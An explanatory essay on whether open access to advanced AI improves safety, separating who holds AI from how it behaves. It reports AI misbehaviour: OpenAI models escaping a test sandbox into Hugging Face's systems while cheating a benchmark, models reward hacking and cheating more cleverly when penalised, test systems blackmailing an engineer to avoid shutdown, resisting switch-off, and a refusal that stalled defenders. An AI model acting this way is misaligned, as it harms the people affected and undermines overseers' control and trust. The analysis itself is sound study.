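# Does giving everyone access to advanced AI make it safer?

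## What "access" and "control" mean in this debate

Advanced AI systems can write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies build them at great cost and then choose how much access to give others. People who worry about the technology disagree over that choice. Some think powerful AI is dangerous mainly when a few companies or governments control it, so spreading it widely would remove much of the danger. Others reply that a system that does not do what its holder intends is dangerous in anyone's hands. Both sides tend to use the word "control", but the first means who holds AI and the second means how AI behaves.

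A recent release shows the difference. In early November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI put its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), people could already use the model through Moonshot's apps and its service for programmers. The release let anyone with the right hardware run their own copy.

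Some dangers shrink with a release like that. Moonshot can no longer cut off a hospital that depends on the model, and a government gains less by leaning on Moonshot. Other dangers grow. A developer whose files have spread has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update protections, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains. Moonshot evidently had this in mind, since it removed hacking-related data from the model's training. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without such measures. (It still beat its predecessor.)

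Publishing a model's file leaves the danger from flaws in the model roughly the same. If Kimi K3.1 Pro already has a flaw that makes it act against its user's wishes halfway through a long task, every downloaded copy will have it too. More people will run into the flaw, though more can also look for it.

### The control problem and the political problem

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two problems that extremely advanced AI would raise. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions that AI empowers use it for the common good.

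Suppose one family in a village owns the only car, and its brakes fail on wet roads. The neighbours are tired of asking for lifts, so someone gives every household an identical car. The family no longer has power over the village, but there are now forty cars with brakes that fail in the rain. If a mechanic had fixed the brakes instead, the car would be safe, but the family would still decide who gets a lift to the hospital.

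The example is too simple in one respect, because with AI, a change meant to address one problem can affect the other. Bostrom thought that openness would make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI, which bears on the political problem. But it would also narrow the gaps between competing developers, and a leader with close rivals cannot easily stop for six months to finish its safety work. So "who holds it?" and "does it do what the holder wants?" need separate answers, even though the answers affect each other.

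Harms divide along a similar line. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause, such as when a criminal has a model write the code for a break-in. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, limits the term to cases in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and classes lesser failures as malfunctions. The wider definition suits the argument about access better, because a small failure and a catastrophic one can come from the same design fault.

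Perfect obedience would prevent loss of control but not misuse, because an obedient model would also help a poisoner. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests, and a model that refuses is doing what its designer intends rather than what its user intends. Bostrom's definition becomes harder to apply once a model leaves the company, because someone who downloads and retrains it becomes partly its designer. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's tendency to act in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Their definition allows for this because the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

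### Degrees of access

Openness comes in many forms, and each is a matter of degree. Bostrom imagines a laboratory so open that webcams and microphones let outsiders follow its management meetings. In practice, public access ranges from using a chatbot to having a model's full set of files.

A chatbot user types a request and reads the answer, while the model runs on the company's computers. The company can see the request, block it, ban the account, change the model overnight or close the service. In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to strengthen its protections. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Anthropic's oversight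 of the system its models run on.

A paid service for programmers, usually called an API, connects the same model to other people's software. Customers can send it thousands of requests automatically, give it standing instructions and tools, and build a product around it. The developer can still monitor, update and withdraw the model, but with less visibility, because it sees the customer's traffic and may know little about the people using the customer's product. A model that its developer offers only as a service, whether by chatbot or API, is called a closed model.

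Access changes most when people can get a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, a broader term for these learned numbers. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights. People who download the weights can run the model without a company monitoring them. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a general model to write in its house style, while someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing requests.

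Safeguards are the training and outside checks meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully. When a model's file is copied to someone else's computer, outside checks such as filters and account bans remain on the developer's computers. The trained refusals are copied with the file, but the new holder can remove them deliberately or weaken them by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the damage.

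After release, the developer can do very little because nobody can recall the weights. It can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it. It can attach a licence, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that licences bind anyone who means harm. Meta's terms, for example, prohibited military use, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted its models anyway. Most of the developer's influence has to come before release, as when Moonshot took out the hacking data.

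Outsiders who also have the training data and code can inspect what the model learned from. If they have enough compute (chips and processing time), they can also rebuild it from scratch with changes. The developer had already lost control over the copies in circulation, and it now also loses control over how others make the next model. Releasing the data and code along with the model is roughly what "open source" means in its strict sense, though Bengio and colleagues note continuing disagreement about which components a developer must publish. Many models marketed as "open" come without their training data.

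Compute also limits who benefits from downloadable weights. Even compressed to half a byte per number, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory can hold. Most people who want it will rent it from a company that runs it and can monitor and ban users much as Moonshot could, though a banned user can go to another host. But *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier, the most capable systems at a given time, within a year or less.

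The degree of access that a developer announces does not always last. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers and others whom it approved case by case. A week later the weights had leaked, and anyone could download them. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) discusses this leak alongside a case at Google Research, which withheld the code for a method of copying visual styles because of possible harm. One person reproduced the method in 11 days and published it.

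### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies that widen access often say that they are democratising AI. Seger and colleagues found four different aims behind the phrase:

- Democratising use means making AI easier for a wide range of people to use, through lower prices or simpler interfaces.
- Democratising development means helping more people build and alter AI systems. More than 1,000 volunteers, for example, spent a year making BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
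- Democratising profits means spreading the money. Under a proposed "Windfall Clause", a company would bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they ever exceeded a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output.
- Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects influence over decisions about it, through legislation, say, or through an assembly of citizens drawn by lot.

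These aims can conflict. A model that finds new medicines can also find new poisons, and few people outside pharmaceutical research have much use for such a model. If the public had a real say, it might let only a few designated researchers run the model and share the resulting medicines with everyone who needs them. That would be democratic governance, but it would restrict use. Seger and colleagues think governance should take precedence here, because the other three aims are good only so far as they match the interests and values of the people affected. They suggest that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility". Someone who believes that a majority should not take tools away from individuals will reject their ranking, but can still accept the distinction.

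In Bostrom's terms, all four meanings fall mainly under the political problem. A model could be free to use and open to modification, with its profits widely shared and a citizens' assembly overseeing it, and still not do what anybody intended. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) come closer to connecting the two problems in *Democratic AI is Possible*. They argue that democratising AI effectively requires democratic alignment as well as democratic governance, so that the public would influence the values a system acts on. This still assumes there is some way to make the system act on those values.

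### How widely available AI is in late 2026

Access through chatbots is already widespread. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week, though adoption was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. By December, more than a billion people used AI.

Downloadable models have become strong too, and the best are Chinese. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported awe among developers and alarm in Washington. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged policymakers not to ban open weights.

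How far such models trail the closed ones depends on how the gap is measured. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put it at less than a year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure, 93 days as of 3 December 2026. This is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the current best open-weight score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro held that score, 337, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out, and it widened because a month passed without a better open-weight model.

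A single test can make the gap vanish. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the model 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. Broader or more guarded measures tend to lengthen it:

| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |
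| Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), mid-2026 | Hacking ability | 4–7 months |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a still larger gap. In its April 2026 tests, DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The estimates probably differ partly because of the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the smaller estimates may be too low.

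By all of these estimates, keeping a model closed delays the spread of its abilities by months rather than many years. But the estimates compare only models that the public can use in some form. Raschka points out that laboratories may have achieved the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their staff's lead over everyone else is longer than any of these estimates.

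## The case for putting advanced AI in everyone's hands

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could threaten human civilisation once it surpassed human intelligence, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk voiced similar fears. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in Time that AI was already "in 1 billion or 2 billion hands", unlike in the usual dystopian film, where one or two groups fight for control of "the AI". He wrote that a child in Africa with a smartphone had better access to knowledge than the American president had twenty years earlier. Kurzweil expected groups to keep fighting, each with the help of AI, but he took some comfort from the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that violence had fallen steeply over the centuries.

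Kurzweil did not think widespread access was enough to make AI safe. He also wanted ethical guidelines like those that followed the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and he thought the most important work was improving human institutions. The people he counted as having AI had access to it through their phones. A child with a phone could ask a company's system questions but could not inspect or change it.

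Musk soon settled on a similar answer. On 11 December 2015 he and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, launched OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) said in its founding statement that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and spread as broadly and evenly as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day, quotes that sentence with "safely" at the end, a word that OpenAI's page no longer has.

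The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Elon Musk and Sam Altman for the launch of OpenAI. Musk said the founders had considered whether it would be better to have many AIs or a few, and thought many was probably better. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but said everyone would be able to use it, not "just Google". Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which reproduces much of the interview, objects that nobody may be able to "use" a superhuman AI at all.

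Levy then asked whether OpenAI would empower him if he were Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that people already protect themselves against Dr. Evil, because most humans are good and together they can contain the rest. He thought many AIs would contain bad actors in the same way. He worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went "off the rails" or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. These are two different kinds of risk, loss of control and misuse.

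The view now has much wider backing. In July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a group of companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories when it came out on 24 July. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that both offer mostly closed models. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Willison (2026) put the total at 235 by 2 August. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a warning about cyberattacks and biological attacks. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, and it plans to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s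 Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026), while closed developers make their money by selling access to models that only they hold.

People who hold this view usually give several reasons at once. There are at least four, and they rest on different premises, so one could be wrong and the others still right.

### Balance: the many contain the few

Altman's reply to Levy is an argument from balance. It needs these premises:

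- Most people who get powerful AI will use it decently, and enough of them will help to stop those who do not.
- No single AI system is much stronger than all the others together.
- The well-meaning majority can notice an attack and respond before the damage is beyond repair.
- AI systems do what their holders want, so that good people end up with good AIs.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, has written the fullest defence of the idea that most people will use AI decently. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that for most of history, societies tried to keep safe by reserving education and power for an elite. Enlightenment thinkers asked what would happen if everyone got an education and a vote. Their opponents, such as the French philosopher Joseph de Maistre, thought people too wicked to be free, and Howard thinks the results have proved them wrong.

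Howard finds the same mistake in what sociologists call "elite panic", the tendency of those in charge to assume that the public will behave badly in a disaster. His example, taken from the writer Rebecca Solnit, is the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, which turned people against one-party rule and revived civil society. He wants to ask the Enlightenment question again, this time about "the full power of AI". He grants that there will still be bad guys, but says most people will use the models "to create, and to protect".

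*Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of OpenAI's founding that gives a different version of the argument. Over dinner, the founders discussed whether a few AI systems under big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They chose many, reasoning that independent AI bots would stop bad bots in the way that people jointly stop evil actors. In this version the AIs themselves do the restraining, so the argument can hold even if some disobey their holders, provided that most behave well and can deal with the rest.

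In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the computer scientist and novelist Naam (2026) would keep people involved in checking AI. He would like the whole community to use their AIs to check each other's. A laboratory would presumably have a rival's model examine its own, so that no company relied only on its own AI for the evaluation.

### Defence: those under attack need equal tools

Unlike the argument from balance, the argument from defence could hold even if half of humanity were wicked. It assumes that attackers will have advanced AI whatever the rules are, and that a defender with clearly worse tools will usually lose. It also assumes that the people who need defending are too many and too scattered for a few companies to protect, and that giving everyone advanced AI strengthens those people more than it strengthens attackers who already have what they need.

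Howard argues that attackers will get the tools. Anyone with access to a model's file can copy it, and criminals are good at using blackmail and bribery to get that access. Others can pay to train their own model. In 2023 Howard estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which a large company or most governments could afford. Naam adds that in many current attacks, the attackers get around the safeguards of closed commercial models instead of using open-weight ones.

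A closed developer can cut off a customer it catches misusing its model. Raffi Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and signed the July letter. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he argues that the power to revoke access comes from a contract with customers, and that the attackers Amodei fears were never customers. Many of the laboratories that publish the strongest weights, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, are also outside the US government's jurisdiction. Krikorian somewhat overstates the point about customers, since the people Anthropic banned in 2026 over possible biological weapons work were using its own service.

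The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' in order to detect, simulate and respond to threats. Their best example is from the same month, when OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment in which the company was testing them and got into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to a CNBC interview quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Hugging Face's staff first tried to go through the attack logs with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards could not identify the staff as the victims. They switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack quickly.

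A refusal held Hugging Face up. Fable 5 was presumably capable of reading the logs, so the case supports having a tool that nobody else can withhold more than it supports having one of equal strength. A hospital without programmers to run its own model might also have done less well than Hugging Face, whose business is working with such models.

Few defenders of wide access claim that it makes everyone safe immediately. Naam thinks protecting software will be easier than attacking it in the long run, but he expects break-ins to get worse first because attackers adopt new tools faster. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) calls for more than equal access to tools. He writes that if a model makes it easier to create a new pathogen, society needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He also writes that as models get better at hacking, people should quickly use them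 to secure important infrastructure and the open-source software that so much else depends on.

### Scrutiny: more examiners find more flaws

The letter opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who let anyone read and improve their code when many believed that software would advance only under tight company control. Open-source software now supports most of the internet. The signatories conclude from this that when many people can examine a system, more people find its weaknesses, and that hiding the code mainly hides the weaknesses from people who would fix them. They write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

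Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

- Advanced models contain flaws that their developers miss or keep quiet about.
- Outsiders who hold the weights can find flaws that they could not find by sending questions to a service.
- Enough of the people who find a flaw report it instead of exploiting it.
- Someone can repair the flaw, and the repair reaches the copies that people are using.

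Researchers who have a model's weights can study it more closely. They can watch the calculations inside it as it produces an answer, or fine-tune it to see how easily its behaviour changes, and the company cannot close their accounts if their tests look suspicious. Howard imagines the world's best academics in computer security and biological weapons all working this way and publishing what they find. He asks whether people would feel safer with that than with a handful of staff at one company.

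He also points to the origins of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies warn that AI might be catastrophic, yet they build the most powerful models because, they say, nobody can properly understand the risks without access to the best systems. If that is right, it is hard to see why it would apply only to their own employees.

### Anti-monopoly: nobody should hold decisive power alone

Howard wrote his essay against a 2023 proposal, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* called for safety standards for the most capable models and raised the possibility of licensing their developers. If AI levels off as a useful but ordinary technology, Howard thinks licensing would do little good and perhaps a little harm. He thinks it would be most dangerous if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is the future the proposal was written for.

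Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a narrow, supervised service. Staff at the licensed companies can still retrain the full model, study how it works and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Ambitious people then seek jobs at those companies or in the department that licenses them, while others try to steal the model's weights. Even a company with generous founders ends up run by people who are good at chasing profit. Eventually a few groups may become more powerful than any state, and Howard believes that, historically, only violence has undone such a gap in power.

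The essay's underlying argument does not depend on any one law. If only one group had advanced AI, it could gain an advantage that nobody else could overcome, and the rest of society could not take that power back later. No group is trustworthy enough for that kind of power, or would stay so once others began to compete for its place. If everyone has comparable AI, no group gets such an advantage in the first place.

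This argument is the oldest of the four in spirit, and people who have lived under bad governments or work against them make it especially forcefully. Naam's family left an Egyptian dictatorship when he was three. He compares AI to the printing press and notes that Pope Alexander VI demanded full control over the presses in 1501, sixteen years before Martin Luther's theses spread across Germany in print. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly worries that governments could interfere with access to information if open models disappeared.

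Someone could expect open models to lead to more fraud and break-ins and still prefer wide access because it avoids something worse. Naam comes close to this view when he says that every technology has caused damage and that the proposed cures for AI are a step towards totalitarianism. Howard would deal with the damage by regulating how people use AI. He would hold those who cause harm liable, require disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and protect dangerous equipment such as DNA printers directly. He considers that a much smaller job than policing all the world's computers.

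Krikorian doubts that freely available model weights are enough to prevent a monopoly. By Mozilla's figures, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but account for only about 4% of the revenue. He thinks power is moving to the software around a model, which determines what the model can access, remember and do. The large laboratories are restricting access to that software, and he compares their customers to farmers who own a tractor but can't control its software because the manufacturer does.

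### Using a service and holding a model

Putting AI "in everyone's hands" can mean letting everyone use a company's AI cheaply, or giving everyone their own copy. OpenAI now mostly means the first. Altman writes in his principles that either a handful of companies will hold the power of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or people will hold it "in a decentralized way", and that the second is much better. But he describes the aim as letting users accomplish more and more "with our services". Two months later, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities). They write that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", yet neither document commits the company to publishing the weights of its best models. In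 2015, Altman had told Levy that everyone would be able to use and repurpose whatever OpenAI developed.

A company that offers AI as a service can still limit access later. Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which a developer that has published its weights can hardly do. He also wants democratic processes, not just the laboratories, to settle the key decisions about AI. OpenAI would still hold the power to limit access, but with a political check on it.

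For some users, the choice between a closed AI service and a model they can download can be a matter of life and death. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest with an AI assistant. He explains that if she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her plans pass through a company's computers, where a government can request them or a spy can steal them. She may also be unable to pay, because closed services usually require a credit card from a bank they trust. With a downloaded model, she doesn't have to trust a company with her plans or get its permission. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need.

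The four arguments depend on downloadable weights to different degrees. The scrutiny argument depends on them most, because outsiders can test a service but cannot look inside it. Defenders can rely on a service only as long as its provider agrees to help, and Hugging Face ran into trouble on this point. A billion people with good chatbots may be a real force for balance, though they would all be relying on a few companies' systems. Naam argues that several competing closed companies are already much safer than a monopoly, and that open weights add further protection.

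### Which arguments bear on the control problem

The anti-monopoly argument concerns what Bostrom calls the political problem. It would be just as strong if every AI system did exactly what its holder wanted, and perhaps stronger, because a perfectly obedient AI is what a tyrant would most want. The letter's signatories go slightly beyond this argument when they warn that a few closed models create "single points of failure", since a design flaw in a model everyone depends on would be such a failure.

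Better tools for defenders mainly protect against misuse. They can also limit the damage when an AI system acts against its developer's intentions, as OpenAI's models did in July, but they do not change how the system behaves.

Whether the balance argument addresses the control problem depends on the version. The reply to Dr. Evil assumes the problem is solved, since it takes for granted that AIs do what their holders want. The founders' dinner version, which concerns bad bots, does address it, as does Altman's, which concerns a single AI going off the rails. Both offer a way to contain a badly designed system after it has gone wrong.

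Of the four, scrutiny is the most directly relevant to the control problem, because outside examiners look for flaws, including those that make a system act against its designers' intentions. It is also the only one that could lead to a better design.

Howard gives the control problem little space because he regards a model as a mathematical function that can do no harm until someone uses it. He therefore looks for safety in how people use models. Altman and Pachocki treat the control problem as a separate task, and write that powerful systems must remain aligned with human intent and under human control however widely they are shared. Naam says he would change his mind about wide access if he believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

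## The case that safety depends on design

The opposing argument starts from a possibility that Naam sets aside, that an AI model might be dangerous by itself even if everyone who had it meant well. People who take that possibility seriously think the first question is whether the model itself is safe, not who should have it.

Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, argued that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superhuman AI, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory". It would mean that somebody had working control over the first superintelligence, which Alexander did not expect.

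To explain why, Alexander used the example of Google Maps. Its engineers had worked for years on a fairly simple task, and tens of millions of people tested the result every day, yet it still occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff. Google can correct a mistake like that, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist correction. Even if it understood that they never meant it to have the goal it ended up with, that would give it no reason to change the goal.

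The argument against relying on access has four premises:

1. An AI system is safe only if it does roughly what the people responsible for it intend.
2. Whether it does so depends on its design, including whatever goals it acquired in training.
3. Giving more people access changes who holds the system and leaves its design as it was.
4. Nobody yet knows how to design systems more capable than people so that they reliably do what their designers intend.

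It follows that giving everyone access cannot, on its own, make advanced AI safe.

Supporters of wide access can question the first and third premises. They can say that access does change designs, because outsiders find flaws and someone repairs them. That may well be true, but the repair makes the system safer, so access helps only if it leads to a repair. Supporters can also say that a society can live with some unsafe AI systems, as it lives with some dangerous people, so long as other systems contain them. This is a better reply, but it depends on those systems working properly, and Bostrom points out that copies of one design might all share a flaw.

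People now run models as agents, which take hundreds of steps after a single instruction and can do harm the user didn't ask for. OpenAI staff were using their models in a test when the models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which the staff had not told them to do. Howard's view that a model can do no harm until someone uses it is true of a file on a disk, but it doesn't rule out this kind of harm.

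### The bomb made from a Model T

Alexander opens his essay with a story set in 1920. Some members of the elite foresee the atomic bomb and worry that the first country to build one will rule the world, since uranium is scarce and one country could control the supply. Their physicists then discover a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T engine. Its one drawback is that any mistake in building it sets it off on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. The elites declare the monopoly problem solved and mail instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

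Nobody in the story is wicked, and the plan does prevent a monopoly. But wide access makes matters much worse in the story, which is a stronger conclusion than the four premises support. That result depends on how Alexander set up the story. Every household builds its own bomb and can make its own mistake, and the usual mistake kills everyone, so nobody can learn from it. Most people who download a model today run the same finished file, so they are not much like the households. Those who retrain the model are more like them, since each can introduce a new fault.

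Alexander then replaces Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his own for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral has no evil plans but wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his work before he finishes testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on. Openness therefore risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

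Suppose twenty laboratories can all build the same system. One would test it for three years before releasing it, eighteen for a year, and the last for a weekend. The system would be released after a weekend, however cautious the laboratories were on average. Adding another laboratory could make the release earlier but not later.

Two things weaken this argument. First, Dr. Amoral needs a supercomputer, so the most careless organisation with a very large data centre sets the pace, and careless organisations with one are far rarer than careless people. Second, Alexander was writing about plans for a machine that nobody had yet switched on, whereas Moonshot released a model that customers were already using. A careless developer gains less from a model like that, although it can still train the model further without testing the result.

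Alexander considered the danger of monopoly and found it less alarming than extinction. If a company gained power slowly, he thought, the government would notice and break it up or regulate it. If a company gained power too fast for the government to respond, AI would already be advancing so quickly that giving everyone the research would be reckless. This argument assumes that the government is willing to step in and is not seizing power itself, which Naam, whose family left a dictatorship, would be unlikely to accept.

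### If progress is gradual

The essay's argument depends on two assumptions, that controlling a powerful AI is hard and that there will be a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from modest to overwhelming ability. Alexander imagined an AI that was as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February had proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. His evidence came from evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only some tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. Perhaps, he thought, most of the difficulty is in reaching a cow's level of intelligence, and going further only requires scaling up.

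He did not claim to be certain of either assumption. He thought the benefits of openness were too vague to justify the risk, but he conceded that if AI improved slowly, there would probably be many roughly equal systems that people could adjust until they cooperated. The main worry would then be who controlled the systems, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense.

Progress since 2015 has been fast, but it has not looked like his example. AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, after years in which each generation of models was somewhat better than the last. (There is no ring around the sun.) His conclusions depend on the two assumptions to different degrees:

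| Conclusion | Needs a sudden jump? | Needs control to be hard? |
|---|---|---|
| Access alone cannot make AI safe | No | Yes |
| Careless developers release first | No | No |
| One careless developer can doom everyone at a stroke | Yes | Yes |
| Rival AIs have no time to balance one another | Yes | No |

If AI progresses gradually, safety still depends on design, but developers have more than one chance to get it right. When each system is only a little better than the last, a careless developer's failures come early, while they are still small enough for others to notice and respond. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* grants that smooth progress may leave plenty of time to correct mistakes. It argues that there would be only one chance if AI crossed a threshold beyond which it improved itself faster than people could follow.

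Extra time helps only if people use it. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes how people could lose control slowly as well as quickly. An office worker teaches an AI to do her job, the people above her do the same, and eventually the AI runs the organisation, though no single step looks like a takeover. As people do less of the thinking, they get worse at it and depend more on the machines.

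The jump may also still be coming. In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, predicted much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) explain in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

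Others are calmer. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne expects no "doom and gloom in the next five years", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), though she too wants more work on the risks. Christiano's coin flip is a judgement that nobody can check. Researchers have observed the cheating, so there is currently better evidence that control is hard than that there will be a sudden jump.

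### A machine with the wrong objective

Alexander says little in his essay about why a powerful AI would end up with the wrong goal. Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the field's standard textbook, gave a reason in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In an article adapted from the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. But people cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective always leaves something out.

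Suppose that people care about speed and safety, and value a unit of safety ten times as much as a unit of speed. They ask a machine for speed but forget to mention safety. The machine finds a plan that gains one unit of speed and loses five of safety. The plan scores +1 by the machine's objective, so the machine adopts it. By the people's own values, it scores 1 − 50, or −49. Because the objective gives no weight to safety, the machine will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain in speed.

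A weak machine may never find such a plan, but a more capable one searches further and finds more of them. Russell therefore expects the problem to grow as AI improves. In *AI could be a disaster for humanity* (Piper, 2019), he said the quickest way to cure cancer might be to give the disease to millions of people and run all the trials at once. Listing forbidden methods does not solve this. He said people have been writing tax law for 6,000 years and companies still find loopholes.

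Russell argues that we can't rely on the usual answer, switching the machine off, because a sufficiently intelligent machine will have anticipated that. It would resist even without a fear of death, because it will fail at almost any objective if it is off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing people. Russell accepts that it might understand, but argues that this won't change what it does if its objective leaves that trouble out.

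Russell's favourite illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and starved because his food turned to gold too. Midas held the power and chose its objective himself, yet he was the first person it harmed.

The argument applies less directly to today's models than to the machines Russell had in mind in 2019, because nobody writes a single objective into a language model. Developers first train it to imitate what people have written, so Russell has adjusted his argument. In November 2026, he said that people want to stay alive and gain power, so machines that imitate them are likely to want the same. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports his main evidence, tests in which AI systems believed that an engineer might switch them off. Some searched the engineer's email, found that he had been misbehaving and blackmailed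 him.

This version of the argument is weaker. Harm follows almost by logic once a machine with a fixed and incomplete objective is capable enough, whereas the harm from imitation depends on which human traits a model picks up, and people also write a great deal about honesty and kindness. Tests designed to provoke blackmail show that it can happen, but not how often it would in ordinary work. The cheating that Christiano describes is closer to the original argument, because developers give a model a score to maximise in later training, the score leaves out part of what they want, and the model exploits the omission.

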